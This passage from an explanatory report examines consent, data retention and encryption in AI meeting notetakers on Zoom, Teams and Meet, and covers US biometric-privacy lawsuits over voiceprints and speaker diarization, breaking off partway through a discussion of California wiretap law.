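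In *Recording notification prompts* (2024), a thread on Zoom's user forum, an experienced Zoom user explains that the recording continues whether or not anyone responds to the disclaimer. The host can later generate a report of who consented, according to Queens College's *Enabling the Recording Disclaimer*. Such a report would be weak evidence that the supplier agreed freely, since the alternative was to leave a meeting with a customer. Whether staying on a call counts as valid consent in Europe is a question for regulators, and Spain's has published guidance on transcription.

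By default, Teams also includes everyone in recordings and transcripts without asking them, according to Microsoft's *Manage Teams recording policies for meetings and events*. But the host's employer can turn on "Require participant agreement for recording and transcription", which is stricter than Zoom's disclaimer. If Ana's employer has done this, Teams mutes the other participants and turns off their cameras and screen sharing when she starts recording (Topedia, *Explicit recording consent for VoIP calls in Microsoft Teams*, 2026). The supplier has to agree before Teams includes their voice, picture or shared screen. Microsoft (2024) extended the same requirement to Copilot, its AI assistant.

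With the Teams consent option on, a participant who ignores the prompt stays out of the recording, while one who ignores Zoom's disclaimer is recorded. The Teams approach is closer to the GDPR's rule that silence is not consent.

The Teams option has gaps, though. According to Microsoft, people who dial in to a meeting by phone can consent using their keypad. But when the company extended the option to one-to-one calls in early 2026, it treated anyone on an ordinary phone line as having consented automatically. Microsoft's *New policy setting to require explicit consent for recording and transcription* (2025) says they will get a real choice later. Until then, if Ana uses Teams to call the supplier's phone, Teams will treat the supplier as having consented once they answer.

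Shared meeting rooms are another gap. The University System of New Hampshire turned the option on in October 2024, but according to USNH's *Teams Meetings*, the change did not affect Teams Rooms, Microsoft's equipment for such rooms. Even if it had, a single prompt couldn't show that everyone sitting in front of a shared device agreed.

On-screen notices also don't reach people who aren't on the call. Google now lets Android users put a phone on the table and have Meet take notes of an in-person conversation. The other people at the table can't see the pencil icon, so they depend on the phone's owner to tell them. If Ana did this in a café, the phone could also pick up people at the next table without their knowledge.

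### What happens if the supplier refuses

On Zoom, a supplier who objects to the recording can leave or ask Ana to stop it. On Teams with the consent option turned on, the supplier can stay and listen but can't speak or appear on camera, which makes it hard to negotiate.

Meet's consent option includes a better alternative, called Quick Stop. If the employer has enabled it and host controls are off, a participant who doesn't want to be recorded can stop the recording for everyone and stay in the meeting. But only people in the host's organization can do this. Ana's colleague could stop the recording with a click, while the supplier, who has less influence over Ana's employer, could only continue or leave. When there is no consent prompt for AI notes, Ana's colleague can likewise stop them at any time unless host controls are on, but the supplier has to ask someone else to.

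### Where the files go

Meet saves a recording in the organizer's Google Drive. The recording shows whoever is speaking and anything they present, and Meet may also save the chat. If the recording starts at the scheduled time, participants from the organizer's organization get access automatically.

By default, Google shares AI notes with "Invited guests in your organization" (Google, 2026), which means every colleague on the calendar invitation, including those who skipped the meeting. The supplier can see that a notes document is attached to the calendar event but can't open it unless someone shares it. If Gemini wrote down the wrong price, the supplier might not find out until Ana's employer relied on it. The GDPR gives the supplier a right to request a copy of their personal data, but they may not think to ask if they don't know about the error.

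Google Meet's notes can now include screenshots of slides and other presented material, and by default Meet can take these even when nobody is recording the meeting. Google (2026) says it notifies presenters and lets them turn the screenshots off.

Zoom sends the summary first to the host, who can edit it before sharing it. The New School's *How to Use Meeting Summary with AI Companion* warns that if participants haven't shared their pronouns, the language model chooses pronouns for them. Ana's records could therefore list a supplier with a gender that the software guessed.

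Each platform lets customers change how long it keeps files. Google keeps Meet recordings for three months by default, and Microsoft deletes Teams recordings and transcripts after 120 days. Emerson College keeps Zoom recordings for 180 days, then another 30 in the trash. Google keeps Gemini Live recordings much longer, for 18 months by default. The limits on meeting recordings don't apply to copies. Unless an administrator prevents it, people can download a Meet recording and keep it indefinitely. Any participant can delete the AI summary that Meet now posts in the meeting's chat, but the full notes stay in Drive.

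| | Zoom | Teams | Google Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a recording | Host | Organizer or presenter | Host; also the host's colleagues if host controls are off |
| Who can start AI notes | Host or co-host; can also start automatically | Users with a Copilot license | Host; also the host's colleagues if host controls are off; can also start automatically |
| Recording: notice and agreement | Disclaimer, usually with a spoken announcement; stay or leave | On-screen notice; agreement only if the employer requires it | On-screen notice; agreement only if the employer requires it |
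| Transcription: notice and agreement | Recording disclaimer, if the transcript comes from a cloud recording | Same option as for recording | On-screen notice; separate consent setting |
| AI summary: notice and agreement | Notice that the AI is active, with a disclaimer | Same option as for recording | On-screen notice and pencil icon; separate consent setting |
| Someone who refuses, where the platform asks | Leaves | Stays muted and off camera | Leaves; the host's colleagues may be able to stop the capture |
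| Where a recording goes | Host's Zoom account or computer | Microsoft's OneDrive or SharePoint | Organizer's Google Drive |
| How long a cloud recording lasts | Customer decides (180 days at Emerson, plus 30 in the trash) | 120 days by default | Three months by default |
| Who can open a recording | Host and people the host shares it with | Invited colleagues; outsiders if someone shares it | Participants from the organizer's organization; outsiders if someone shares it |

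Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For a recorded meeting, Ana's employer would normally be the controller and the platform a processor, so the supplier should send any request for a copy or a deletion to the employer.

### Voice and face profiles in Teams

A voice recording becomes biometric data when software processes it to identify the speaker. Teams does this for employees who enroll. Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment* explains that they can record a voice sample or let Teams build a profile from their speech, usually over a couple of meetings. For a face profile, Teams captures images of the employee.

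Employers decide whether voice and face enrollment is available, and each employee then decides whether to enroll. Since March 2025, enrollment has been available unless the employer switches it off, according to Microsoft's *New policy for voice and face enrollment will default to "On"*. Having this choice is much better for Ana than automatic enrollment, although European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely refuse something their employer wants.

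When users enroll their voice in Teams by recording a sample, Teams keeps the audio, and they can download it. If Teams instead builds the voice profile from meetings, it keeps the profile but no audio, so they have nothing to download. Teams also keeps the images used to create a face profile, and users can download those. Administrators can't download any of this data.

Teams deletes a profile immediately if the employee unenrolls, within 90 days if the employer deletes the employee's account, and after a year without use. Employees can still delete their profiles after an administrator has switched enrollment off, which suggests that switching it off doesn't delete them. In spring 2026 Microsoft began letting administrators delete profiles themselves, for one person or many at once, according to its *New enrollment dashboard and data deletion controls in Teams Admin Center*.

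If Ana joins a Teams call from the kitchen, the Voice Isolation feature uses her voice profile to reduce background noise and other people's voices, so Ben's call to the clinic is less likely to end up in the supplier's recording. Her laptop keeps an encrypted copy of the profile, which Teams replaces when it expires after 14 days. This filtering is close to what the EDPB recommends for voice assistants, but it requires Microsoft to hold a biometric profile of Ana to protect Ben.

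The other main use is to work out who is speaking in a shared meeting room, so that the transcript and Copilot attribute remarks to the right people. Employers control this with a separate setting. Only employees who enrolled have a profile, but if the supplier comes to the office, Teams may have to compare their voice with the profiles of Ana and her colleagues to establish that it doesn't match any of them. Microsoft doesn't retrieve profiles from other organizations, so the supplier would remain unidentified even if they had enrolled at their own company.

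Plaintiffs in the United States argue that Microsoft and Zoom make voiceprints even of people who never enrolled, simply by telling speakers apart.

### What end-to-end encryption prevents

On an ordinary video call, encryption protects the audio and video between each participant's device and the platform's servers. The servers can decrypt both, which is how they produce a recording, transcript or summary.

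With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices have the keys. The server passes on data it can't read, so it can't transcribe the conversation or compare anyone's voice with a profile. All three platforms offer some form of this protection. Google's version for Meet, client-side encryption, lets the customer rather than Google control the keys.

Users lose features as a result. In October 2026 Google expanded Meet's live speech translation to 63 languages, but it doesn't work in client-side encrypted meetings. If Ana and the supplier don't share a language, they may have to choose between understanding each other and keeping Google from processing what they say. A platform could avoid this by running the AI on the participants' own devices, if those devices were powerful enough.

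A platform may be able to read a call even if it describes the call as "encrypted". Also in October, Google began adding post-quantum cryptography to all Meet calls, to stop eavesdroppers from storing traffic and decrypting it later with a quantum computer. AI notes still work on ordinary calls with this protection, so Google's servers must be able to read those calls.

End-to-end encryption doesn't stop Ana from recording the supplier either. Her laptop has to decrypt the call to play it, so a third-party notetaker that captures the computer's audio can record it.

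### Zoom's 2023 terms and training on meetings

A platform that processes a call to summarize it could also use the call to train AI models. In March 2023, Zoom changed its terms of service to give itself broad rights to use customers' content, including for machine learning and AI training. The change attracted little attention until August, when a technology website pointed it out and many users objected.

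Zoom first promised not to train on audio, video or chat without consent. It explained that this consent came from account owners and administrators, who decided whether to turn on its AI features and share data for product improvement, while other participants received a notice. Ana's employer could therefore have allowed Zoom to train on the supplier's words. A few days later, Zoom promised not to train on this content at all, even with consent.

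Customers' guides still include that promise. According to St. Edward's University's *ZOOM AI Companion Meeting Summary*, Zoom does not use audio, video, chat, screen sharing or attachments to train its own AI models or anyone else's. The promise covers everyone on the call, including the supplier. Zoom may still use data from people's interactions with its AI features to run the service, fix problems and provide support.

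Microsoft similarly says it doesn't use voice and face profiles to train any models. Google says that Meet's speech translation neither stores voice data nor trains models on users' voices. Each of these promises covers only one feature, so customers have to rely on their wider contract to determine whether the companies may train on an ordinary recording or transcript. A platform that trained models on meetings for its own purposes would find it hard to claim that it was merely a processor.

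### *Thele v. Google*

In 2025 Thomas Thele and another user sued Google, alleging that it had enabled Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without their knowledge or consent. They alleged that users once had to opt in through a setting called "Smart features", but that Google later turned it on by default for everyone who didn't switch it off. Thele said he never turned it on and nobody told him about the change, according to the National Law Review. He wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose private communications Gemini had tracked this way.

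The plaintiffs relied on California's wiretap law, among others. They argued that Gemini could have learned about their finances, health or work from their messages and meetings. According to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*, Google asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, arguing that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that anyone accessed their data or that they had suffered any harm.

Judge Noel Wise agreed on July 7. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or faces a real threat of one. According to Wen, writing on a law firm's class-action blog, the judge reasoned that the complaint listed kinds of sensitive information Gemini could have seen but gave no example of anything it had read. The ruling therefore didn't decide whether Google needed the plaintiffs' consent.

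The plaintiffs had already amended their complaint, and the judge allowed them to amend it again, according to Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026). There appears to have been no later ruling.

The plaintiffs had a difficult task because email users can't normally see what an AI model did with a particular message. Someone in a Meet call with AI notes could be more specific, since the notes show which remarks Gemini processed. But that person would probably have seen the notice and the pencil icon, so Google could argue that they consented by staying in the call.

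The judge also refused to let the plaintiffs seek an order against future tracking, partly because they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature". That is a reasonable answer to people complaining about their own accounts, but it wouldn't work for the supplier, because switching off Gemini in the supplier's account doesn't stop it from taking notes in Ana's.

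## Microsoft, Zoom and Meta in court: when telling voices apart makes a voiceprint

Ana's transcript of Monday's meeting is of little use if it doesn't show whether she or the supplier agreed to pay for delivery. When people join from their own accounts, software can often identify each speaker by account. When they share a microphone, it has to compare their voices, which engineers call diarization. In lawsuits against Microsoft and Zoom, Illinois residents allege that the companies' meeting tools analyze voices this way and thereby create voiceprints, which Illinois law protects. A third case, against Meta, concerns voice messages and calls that the company may never have used to identify anyone.

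### How software tells speakers apart

Diarization software first cuts a recording into short stretches of speech, leaving out the silences. A neural network turns each stretch into a speaker embedding. The software then scores how similar the embeddings are and clusters them, putting similar ones in the same group. If it works, each group contains one person's speech. The software doesn't need anyone's name or a voice sample recorded in advance.

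Real embeddings typically contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three stretches of Monday's meeting produce these embeddings:

- A: (0.9, 0.1)
- B: (0.8, 0.2)
- C: (0.1, 0.9)

A common way to compare them is cosine similarity. It treats each embedding as an arrow on a graph and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. To calculate it, the software multiplies the two first numbers, multiplies the two second numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

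A and B: (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.906 × 0.825) = 0.99

A and C: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.906 × 0.906) = 0.22

B and C score 0.35. With a threshold of 0.7, the software groups A and B as "Speaker 1" and labels C "Speaker 2". With a threshold of 0.3, it could also join C to B and count only one speaker.

### One set of numbers, two uses

So far the software has separated Ana from the supplier without identifying either of them. If the company now deletes the embeddings, it keeps a transcript with two speaker labels and has nothing to compare with later recordings.

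The software could instead store C with the supplier's name and use it for speaker identification. If a voice at next week's meeting produces the embedding (0.2, 0.8), it will score 0.99 against C, and the software can add the supplier's name to the transcript even if the supplier is in Ana's conference room and not logged in.

An embedding contains the same numbers whether or not a company uses it as a voiceprint, so nobody can tell from the embedding alone. Whether it serves as a voiceprint depends on what the company stores with it and for how long.

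Meeting platforms also have an option in between. A platform may take the supplier's name from their account, print it beside their words in the transcript, and delete the embedding when the call ends. Much of the argument in the Microsoft case is about whether it matters that the name came from the login rather than the voice.

### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois passed BIPA in 2008. It protects "biometric identifiers", meaning retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, as well as information derived from an identifier and used to identify someone. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, by the compliance company Kaamel, points out that the law never defines "voiceprint". The GDPR's definition of biometric data refers to unique identification, but judges applying BIPA have had to decide whether identification matters.

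Suppose the supplier joins Monday's meeting from Chicago. Under BIPA, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release before it collects the supplier's voiceprint. The company must also publish a policy for keeping such data and for destroying a voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

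People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation, or their actual losses if those are greater, and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. They don't have to show that anyone misused their data, because the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that a violation of the law is enough. BIPA suits then rose from fewer than 100 a year to about 400, before falling below 200 in 2025, according to *Evaluating Litigation Risk* (2026) by Darrow, a firm that estimates the value of lawsuits.

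In 2024 Illinois changed its law to count repeated violations as one if they involve the same person, company and method of collection. If a platform negligently made a voiceprint of the supplier in each of 50 meetings, the supplier could have sought $50,000 before the change but can now seek only $1,000. On April 1, 2026, a federal appeals court held that the change applies retroactively, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

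### *Basich v. Microsoft*

Five Illinois residents sued Microsoft on February 5, 2026, over live transcription in Teams. They allege that Teams measures features of participants' voices, such as pitch, cadence and timbre, and stores the results as numbers so that it can record "who said what, when". They also say Microsoft never asked for their consent or mentioned voiceprints, according to ClassAction.org's *Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Microsoft Teams Unlawfully Captures and Stores Users' Biometric Information* (2026).

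They want to represent everyone whose voiceprint Teams captured this way in Illinois since March 1, 2021, except people who were using a voice profile they had enrolled. Leaving those people out makes strategic sense, since Microsoft could argue that they had agreed. The case is therefore about people like the supplier, who never asked Teams to recognize them.

In May, Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss the case. Law360's *Basich et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026) reports Microsoft's argument that "routine transcription functions" do not create voiceprints because they are not personally identifying. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

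Microsoft's argument is strongest if Teams only separates "Speaker A" from "Speaker B" and then discards the numbers. The plaintiffs allege that it also links the voice patterns to users' names and email addresses. Darrow thinks this allegation could be enough for the case to continue at this stage, when the judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true.

The plaintiffs would later need evidence. According to Darrow's account of the complaint, Microsoft's servers take vocal characteristics from each participant's audio feed. But if Ana and the supplier are on separate feeds, Teams can already identify which account is speaking, and Microsoft may say it has no reason to compare their voices. The plaintiffs would then have to show that Microsoft compares voices anyway, or that the plaintiffs were sharing microphones.

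A 2022 ruling in *Carpenter v. McDonald's* suggests what a court might look for. The plaintiff alleged that an AI system taking drive-through orders also measured customers' voices to recognize people who came back. Kaamel reports that the judge thought features such as pitch, volume or accent could not individually identify someone. He let the case continue because the plaintiff also alleged that the system combined its measurements to pick out particular customers. On that reasoning, greeting a returning customer by name might be evidence that a system used a voiceprint, but a transcript of the customer's order would not be.

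Microsoft could also argue that BIPA doesn't apply because its servers are outside Illinois and the important events did not happen mainly in the state. Darrow describes earlier rulings on this defense as mixed.

### The suit over Zoom's AI Companion

Ken Sheldon and Shanaya Grant sued Zoom on September 25, 2026, alleging that its transcription and summary tool, AI Companion, tells speakers apart by comparing numerical profiles of their voices (Richards, 2026, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*). They say these profiles are voiceprints and that Zoom left it to hosts to get consent. They also allege that ZoomMate, an add-on launched in June, sends data about speakers to other companies, including Salesforce and OpenAI.

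The complaint describes a test in which the plaintiffs' team recorded a meeting with AI Companion on. Guests without a Zoom account allegedly saw only a pop-up saying "AI Companion has been turned on." The team then gave the audio to Scribe, a Zoom tool for developers, along with short, unlabeled voice samples recorded separately. The team says Scribe matched each sample to the right person's speech by voice alone.

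If true, this shows that Zoom software can link a person's speech across separate recordings, at least among a handful of people, but not that Zoom stores anyone's voiceprint. If the team submitted the samples and the meeting together, ordinary diarization could have grouped them, just as it grouped A and B, and then deleted the numbers. The test also used Scribe, so the plaintiffs have to rely on a statement they attribute to Zoom that Scribe runs on the same technology as Zoom's AI features.

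The plaintiffs also cite a Zoom patent from February 2025 that describes extracting voiceprints and storing them alongside user accounts. This is closer to the kind of storage that would weaken Zoom's position. But companies patent many things they never build, so the plaintiffs will need Zoom's internal records to show what AI Companion keeps.

The allegation about hosts matters whatever the records show. If AI Companion does make voiceprints, an on-screen notice that never mentions them could hardly count as the written explanation BIPA requires, and staying in the meeting would not count as a written release. Ana's employer might have a problem too. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, advice to employers from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, recommends that they check whether meeting software creates voiceprints on their behalf.

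### *Delgado v. Meta*

The Meta case is much further along. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued in August 2023 after dictating messages, sending voice recordings and making audio calls on Messenger. She alleges that Meta made a voiceprint from her speech without the notice and release that BIPA requires.

In 2024 Judge Susan Illston dismissed some of the claims but let Delgado continue with those about collection and the lack of a retention policy. Delgado had pointed to Meta patents on identifying people by voiceprint, and to a privacy notice in which Meta said it might collect recordings that could identify users. The judge decided this was enough at that stage, even without proof that Meta had identified Delgado.

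The two sides then argued about what evidence Meta had to hand over. Meta wanted to discuss only technology it had "set up" to analyze the voices of Illinois users. In January 2025, Illston ordered it to disclose more because whether the data could identify someone was "a fundamental issue" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re: Discovery Dispute*, 2025).

Meta later asked Illston to decide the case without a trial. It argued that BIPA does not cover "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used Delgado's recordings to identify her. Illston refused in May 2026, and her decision became public on June 25, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). She wrote that the law applies if Meta *could* have identified Delgado from her voice data. Barnes & Thornburg reports that Delgado had produced evidence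 of systems that link recordings to accounts and others that match data to people by probability.

The judge also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrollment, in which users submit voice samples under their own names. If a company can link a voice to a person in some other way, it doesn't matter that the person never enrolled. That reasoning would help the plaintiffs in the Microsoft and Zoom cases, although the judge in Microsoft's case sits in Washington State and doesn't have to follow Illston's ruling.

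Illston left it to a jury to decide whether Meta had made a voiceprint, and she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes one. In July she refused Meta's request to appeal immediately, saying that an appeals court had already set the standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

### Could the company identify someone, or did it?

That standard comes from *Zellmer v. Meta*, a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington. Someone who didn't use Facebook sued because Meta had computed "face signatures" from photos friends had uploaded. Meta won because the evidence showed that the signatures could not identify anyone. But the court also approved of an earlier ruling against Apple that BIPA applies to a company that could use face scans to identify people, even if it doesn't.

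Companies would prefer a test based on what they actually did. In its request to appeal, summarized in MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), Meta objected to treating a recording as a voiceprint simply because a company has the technology to convert it into something that, combined with other data, could identify the speaker. The objection is serious because Meta could probably turn almost any clear recording into an embedding. If that were enough, almost every clear voicemail on its servers would be a voiceprint, and the law would have little reason to refer to voiceprints instead of voices. A recording could also become a voiceprint years later, if someone else published better software.

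The wording also gives companies some support. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X* reports on a case about hashes, short codes computed from photos. The plaintiff argued that a biometric identifier doesn't have to identify anyone, because the law includes the phrase "used to identify an individual" only in its definition of biometric *information*. The judge disagreed, relying partly on the dictionary meaning of "identifier". This support is limited because the plaintiff had not alleged that the hashes could identify people, so the suit would have failed under either test.

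The best argument for the capability test is that BIPA requires notice and a release before collection, when the company has not yet identified anybody. If the law applied only after the company had identified the supplier by voice, the supplier would learn about the voiceprint too late to refuse it. A leak would also be equally dangerous whether or not the company had used the data, since a thief could match a stolen embedding to the supplier.

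A narrower version of the capability test would answer Meta's main objection. Under this version, a company would have a voiceprint only if it had already computed something from the voice that it could match to a person using its existing data and systems. An unprocessed voicemail would not qualify, but an embedding stored next to an account name probably would. Illston's ruling may be compatible with this test. According to Kaamel, the jury will have to decide whether Meta *processed* Delgado's voice in a way that could identify her, which is a narrower question than whether Meta had the technology to do so.

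No court has applied either test to every use of diarization in a meeting, but the results would probably be as follows:

| What the company does with the supplier's embedding | If it must have identified someone | If the ability to identify is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Labels "Speaker 2", then deletes it | Not a voiceprint | Depends on whether the company could have matched it to a person before deleting it |
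| Uses it in a transcript that takes the supplier's name from their account, then deletes it | Disputed, because the account supplied the name | Probably a voiceprint |
| Stores it without a name | Not a voiceprint | Depends on what other data the company could match it with |
| Stores it with a name and matches it at the next meeting | Voiceprint | Voiceprint |

Deleting a voiceprint protects the supplier against later leaks, but a company that deletes one after ten seconds may still have broken the law, because BIPA's notice requirement applies when the company collects it.

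The capability test has a weakness in how it treats bystanders. Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, lost, whereas Delgado could point to an account linked to her recordings. Ben and a guest without a Zoom account may be harder for a company to identify because they never signed up. The law may therefore protect them less, although they had less choice.

### Every match is a probability

Both tests treat identification as something software either can or can't do. The International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) objected to a similar assumption in *RE: EDPB Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants*, its comments to the European regulators. It wrote that no existing technology can uniquely identify a speaker, because all methods produce probabilities. In one of its examples, software estimates a 35.1% likelihood that a speaker is person A and 34.9% that it is person B.

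The fact that a match is only probable can't be a complete defense for the companies. If a probable match never counted as identification, no list of numbers computed from a voice could be a voiceprint, and the word would have no purpose in BIPA. Alexa's feature for recognizing its users would also fall outside the law.

It does make "capable of identifying" harder to apply because, as ISCA also notes, certainty depends on how many people the software has to choose from. Even a mediocre embedding could show which of the three people on Ana's calendar is talking, but it might be almost useless for finding the supplier among all of Zoom's users. A jury told that a system "can identify" people should ask how often it is wrong and how many people it had to choose from.

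ISCA also raises the practical problem that a company can't use voices to identify who has consented to voice recognition without first analyzing the voices of people who haven't. A meeting platform that needs a written release would have to get it on the joining screen, before the microphone turns on, which again leaves out people who share a device.

### Alexa Voice ID and Siri

Alexa's Voice ID is designed to identify people. Users read a few phrases in the app so that Alexa can recognize them and personalize its answers. In 2025 a federal judge in Illinois let users sue Amazon over the feature as a class. By Amazon's count, about 1.18 million people with Illinois billing addresses enrolled in Voice ID between 2017 and 2023.

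Most of the dispute is about what those users agreed to. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast, the enrollment screen asked them to let Amazon "create, use, improve, and store your Voice ID". The plaintiffs argue that this was not valid notice because it never used a term such as "voiceprint" or "biometric identifier". Their argument seems rather technical, since people who read phrases aloud to teach a device their voice presumably understand that it will recognize them, though they may not understand that the company will keep a biometric record. BIPA requires the company to tell them in writing how long it will keep that record.

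The judge refused to let one plaintiff, Gundersen, represent the class because Gundersen had enrolled in Voice ID years after the lawsuit began. By then he knew, or should have known, what Voice ID did, so Amazon could argue that he had accepted it.

Amazon still denies that Voice ID creates a voiceprint, and the judge left that question for later. The denial will be hard to defend if a voiceprint is a record that can identify a speaker by voice, since Voice ID is meant to do exactly that. In an earlier ruling, the judge refused to dismiss the case despite Amazon's better argument about a plaintiff who never enrolled. Amazon described her as a "total stranger" whom it could not possibly identify, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*.

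The case over Siri is closer to the one over Teams. To recognize words, Siri converts everything a user says to it into "feature vectors", which are lists of numbers describing the sound. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick report in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* that a judge in Cook County certified a class of Illinois Siri users on January 29, 2026. The plaintiffs say that the vectors could identify speakers, whether or not Apple uses them for that.

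Apple argued that the users were too different to form one class, because they activated Siri in different ways and the software had changed since 2014. The judge decided that these differences didn't matter, because Siri computed feature vectors for everyone. Some users had also turned on optional features, but those could at most give them additional claims.

Certification only lets the users bring their claims together. If they win, the effects could reach well beyond Apple, because speech recognition generally works by turning sound into numbers. A company might then need a written release from anyone in Illinois who uses dictation. A court could avoid that result by requiring evidence that the vectors Siri computes can reliably distinguish one speaker from another, not just that they come from a voice.

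The amounts at stake help explain why companies fight over the definition. These totals assume one violation per person:

| Class | People | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams transcription (proposed) | 2.2 million, by Darrow's estimate | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Alexa Voice ID (certified) | 1.18 million | $1.18 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Siri (certified) | 2.6–3.9 million | $2.6–3.9 billion | $13–19.5 billion |

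The Siri range is an estimate. More than 13 million Apple accounts with Illinois addresses were linked to a device that could run Siri, and a former Apple director testified that 20% to 30% of owners turn Siri on.

Companies rarely pay close to these totals. Darrow's model predicts that the Teams case would settle for $41 million to $61 million, or about $19 to $28 per person before legal fees. None of the comparable settlements in its data involved voices, so the prediction is a rough guess, and Microsoft may win. Only 18% of the BIPA cases that Darrow counts as finished ended in a settlement.

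### A Californian who had agreed to Meta's terms

Nicholas Robinson of California also accused Meta of collecting his voiceprint when he made a call on Messenger, and sued under an anti-hacking law. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on September 15, 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) reports that the judge found Robinson had consented to the alleged collection by accepting Meta's terms of service.

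Delgado used the same app, and her case continues in the same federal district. The cases differ mainly in the laws the plaintiffs relied on. An anti-hacking claim depends on whether Meta had permission to take the data, and broad terms can give that permission. BIPA requires a specific explanation and a written release, so a general agreement to Meta's use of personal data is unlikely to be enough. Breyer's ruling therefore doesn't contradict Illston's, and he didn't have to decide what a voiceprint is.

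Meta has also argued that California law applies to Illinois users because its terms say that California law governs disputes. Judge Illston rejected this argument in 2024, saying it would mean "a complete negation" of Illinois's biometric protections for its citizens, Courthouse News Service reported. A federal judge in Illinois took the same view in February 2026, in a case about Messenger and Messenger Kids, according to DLA Piper's *Illinois Law Trumps Meta's California Choice-of-Law Provision in BIPA Class Action* (2026).

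As a result, two friends on the same Messenger call could have different rights. If Meta made voiceprints of both, the friend in Chicago could sue Meta for not getting a written release. The friend in San Francisco would have to sue under another law and explain why Meta's terms did not give the company permission.

### Whether the company has the data

A company may not be liable for a voiceprint it doesn't have, even if the voiceprint clearly identifies someone. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a BIPA suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

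Journalists, voice actors and audiobook narrators face a similar difficulty in a suit against Google. They allege that Google trained voice models on their published recordings and collected their voiceprints in the process. Google has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs can't say which recordings it used or show that it extracted anyone's voiceprint. Only Google knows exactly what went into its training data, so the plaintiffs may not be able to find out unless the judge lets the case continue. Delgado did not have this problem, because she had sent her voice to Meta herself. Users of a meeting notetaker would not have it either if the transcript contains their words. In August a judge let claims over biometric voice data proceed against one notetaker company, Otter.

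Apple has had less success than Samsung in a case about faces in its Photos app. The software reduces each face to 128 numbers, much as diarization does with voices. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge held on September 30, 2026, that copies in Apple's cloud count as Apple's under BIPA even though they are encrypted. The judge also removed one of the three classes from the case.

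If other courts agree, a meeting platform couldn't avoid BIPA just by encrypting speaker embeddings on its servers. It would have a better defense if it computed them on Ana's laptop and never received a copy. That would be safer for the supplier too, but Ana's employer would have the embeddings. The supplier might then need a written release from the employer instead.

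## Otter, Fireflies and Granola: notetakers the other participants did not choose

Zoom, Teams and Meet control their own recording tools, so they can at least tell everyone when one is running. Otter, Fireflies and Granola are separate companies, and a single participant brings one of their notetakers to the meeting. Whether the other participants find out depends largely on how the software captures the audio.

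### Two ways into a meeting

Otter sends a bot to the meeting. To use it for Monday's meeting, Ana would first link her calendar and meeting accounts to Otter. When the meeting began, the bot would join, appear in the list of attendees and send the audio to Otter's servers, which would transcribe it as people talked.

In the *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against Otter, lead plaintiff Justin Brewer says that the bot asked only the host for permission if the host had no Otter account. Brewer also says that if the host had linked an account, the bot could join without anyone agreeing at the time. Otter could email participants a notice before the meeting, but that setting was off by default.

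According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), Otter's bot automatically joins every meeting in a linked calendar, including those the user has declined. Otter then emails notes to the attendees and prompts them to link their own accounts. If an employer later cuts off Otter's access, Otter still has what it captured.

Granola runs on the user's computer instead of joining the call. It captures sound from the microphone, which picks up Ana, and from the computer's audio output, which carries everyone else. Because it captures whatever the computer plays, it works with almost any calling app. A complaint summarized by PPC Land, a marketing news site, alleges that Granola sends this audio to a transcription company, which transcribes it during the meeting. Zoom lists no extra participant, so the supplier sees only Ana and her colleague.

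Having two audio sources also lets Granola separate speakers without comparing voices. It can label words from the microphone as Ana's and the rest as other people's. But if Ben is calling the clinic near her laptop, his words could appear in the transcript as hers.

Granola says it stores no meeting audio on Mac or Windows, and on iPhones it deletes the audio after transcribing it. It may therefore keep less than a notetaker that saves recordings, but the other participants are less likely to notice it.

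### One-party and all-party consent

The federal Wiretap Act generally lets someone record a conversation if one party to it consents, so Ana's own agreement would be enough. This doesn't apply if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). For example, Ana couldn't rely on her own consent if she recorded the supplier to blackmail them.

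California requires everyone's consent under its Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which dates from 1967. Suppose the supplier joins from Los Angeles this time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) sets out four things that section 631 of the state's penal code prohibits:

- tapping a telephone line or making an unauthorized connection to it;
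- reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties;
- using information obtained in either of those ways;
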